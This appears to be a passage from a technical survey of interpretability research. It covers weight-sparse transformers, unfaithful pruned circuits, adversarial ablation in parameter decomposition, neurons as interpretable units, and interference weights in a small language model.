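*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tested individual weights on all kinds of text. A language model wrote a short explanation of when each weight matters, then checked it on new data. The explanations held up for 17% to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones.

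### The cost of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference arises because the fast circuits in a modern GPU are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and cannot process scattered non-zero weights efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

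Wider models gave a better balance between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

Bridges are an attempt to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The sparse model is trained together with a pair of maps at each layer, one that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that converts them back. Each pair works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The training loss penalises errors in the converted activations, as well as changes in the output when the computation starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

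In one test, Gao and colleagues took a string with a double opening quotation mark and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark. They then used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, whose probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests are preliminary. They show that a channel carries related information in the two models, but not that the models share a whole circuit.

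### Small circuits that mislead

In a replication, Drori found that the pruned circuits can be small and interpretable but still unfaithful to the model (cited in Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Drori trained sparse transformers on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had reported, but on the third only some of the sparse models did.

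Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. The original task was to follow a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" for female names and "he" for male ones. In the nonsense version, the right answers were "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had never learned to do this, so it contained no circuit for it. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about ten nodes, but a researcher who saw only the nonsense circuit's size and accuracy would have had little reason to doubt it.

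This is possible because pruning is a form of training. The weights stay fixed, but there are an enormous number of ways to choose 30 nodes from thousands, and a few of them may happen to produce the desired output.

Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the original model but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names. It therefore left out an essential step of the original computation, finding the name.

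The clearest failure concerned prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts:

- use the pronoun that matches the first name;
- use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

If the second name is Samuel instead of Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of about 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been using the second rule alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, even though their loss was as low as that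 of the good circuits.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would rule out this mistake. But the researcher would have to think of the second rule first, and other data sets will have coincidences that nobody notices.

Drori traced part of the problem to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes with a weak influence in the full model can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

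These results are about the pruning method and do not show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average values. Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes.

### Choosing ablations at random or by an adversary

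A developer of another method, parameter decomposition, replied that the problem is removing everything outside the circuit at once. Parts of a network can be important and still cancel each other out. Suppose three parts contribute 2, 5 and −5 to an output, for a total of 2. Removing the second and third parts together leaves the output at 2, so the first part alone looks like a perfect circuit. Removing only the second part changes the output to −3. Because pruning can remove whichever combination gives the desired result, it can remove important parts that cancel out.

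The proposed remedy is to test many combinations of ablations. If fractions a and b of the second and third parts remain, the output is 2 + 5a − 5b. The table shows how far the output moves from 2 under three kinds of test.

| Test | Values of a and b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both parts | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Random ablation | each random between 0 and 1 | 4.2 on average |
| Worst case | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 25 |

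The only circuit that passes the last two tests is the one that keeps all three parts.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds random ablation into training. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which measures an activation's component along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. A second network estimates the importance g of every part for each input, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A part can therefore shrink by any amount if g = 0 but not at all if g = 1. A penalty keeps the importances low so that few parts explain each output.

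Random draws rarely hit the worst combination. With thousands of parts, the errors from random ablations tend to average out, while a carefully chosen combination can add them up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that decompositions trained only on random ablations had some combinations that made the model worse than random guessing. They therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging ablations. In simplified form, the training problem is

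minimise over the parts and g: max over r of D(r) + β Σ gᵖ

where D(r) is the KL divergence between the original output and the output when each part is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r between 0 and 1

This is a bilevel problem. The inner problem is to find the r that does the most damage, and the outer one is to find parts and importances that limit that damage. The full loss also keeps the random ablations. Its other terms favour parts that are used on few inputs and a small remainder when the parts are subtracted from the original weights.

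The hypergradient is simpler here than for tuning a penalty or training an explainer, because the inner and outer problems involve the same D. If the adversary has found the worst r, either a small change in r has no first-order effect on D, or r is at a limit of 0 or 1 and stays there. The inverse-Hessian correction is then zero, so the outer step can treat r as a constant. But the adversary never quite finds the worst r, so training underestimates the possible damage.

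Each adversary step requires another forward and backward pass through the model. Bushnaq and colleagues save time by keeping r from one training step to the next and improving it a little each time, much as SMaT keeps its student instead of training a new one.

### What a stricter test costs

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, far smaller than CodeLlama-13B. The decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) for each token.

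The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With random ablations, the loss was 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training. When only the parts with non-zero importance were kept, the loss was 2.94, equivalent to 12% of the training. A rise of a few per cent in the loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability.

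Stronger adversaries did far more damage, although they could alter only the parts that the decomposition rated as less than fully important.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition is fairly robust against 20 steps but fails completely against 160.

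This failure is only partly evidence against the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an unrestricted adversary is too strict, because it can break even a correct decomposition by exploiting noise. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each push an output up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they usually move it by about 1, since most of the pushes cancel. An adversary that removes all the downward pushes can move it by about 50. To limit this, the adversary in the table had to choose one setting of r for each part and apply it to a whole batch of texts, so it could not tailor its settings to each text.

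There is no agreed limit on how strong the adversary should be. The test accepts false circuits if the adversary is too weak and rejects true ones if it is too strong. Researchers therefore have to report the number of steps and the restrictions on r, just as they have to report the filler for an input mask.

### Neurons as sparse units

Dictionaries and parameter decompositions assume that a network's own neurons are the wrong units to study. Several researchers questioned this in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as those traced through SAE features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one old image network were easy to interpret,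 but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The next month, Goodfire researchers Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

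AI agents also described individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

The surviving neurons change with every token, so nearly every neuron in the model may be needed for some text. The 2.9% figure therefore does not mean that the model contains a fixed circuit with 7.8% of its neurons. Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how the result depends on the model by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share also fell and the number also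 rose in three other families.

An explanation with 286,000 active neurons is sparse relative to the network but far too long for anyone to read. The same analysis found that Tigges and colleagues had left the expert that processes every token untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better ranking of the neurons brought this down to 12%.

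Simple ablation may make such results look better than they are. The reply to Drori mentioned an unverified suspicion that some recent work on neurons has the same problem as the pruned circuits. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together, so they would have missed activations that matter but cancel each other out. But they picked neurons by the strength of their activations instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss, which left much less room for accidental success than Drori's pruning did. Removing random or adversarial subsets of the weak activations would show how much of the result depends on cancellation.

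Two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme examined what neurons add to the output rather than how many neurons are needed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still fire on unrelated texts because it makes the same contribution to the output in each. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

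They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Such an explanation may be long even if each part is readable. In *Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

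### Connections that only add noise

A readable circuit needs readable connections as well as readable units. Turner, Wu and Batson studied the connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied the weight matrices together to find the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it can influence. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

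Some of the large connections are interference weights, which do nothing useful or make the predictions worse. They arise because all the units share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so a useful connection between two units can create accidental ones between others. For example, when the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the network outweigh this connection. Anyone who read the circuit from the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

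Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by how much each one changes the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This worked far better than removing the smallest weights, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model.

A better ranking would probably not help much. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights improved the predictions on average, if only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Turner and colleagues suspect the obstacle is the choice of units. If the model treats tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech, a few connections between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.
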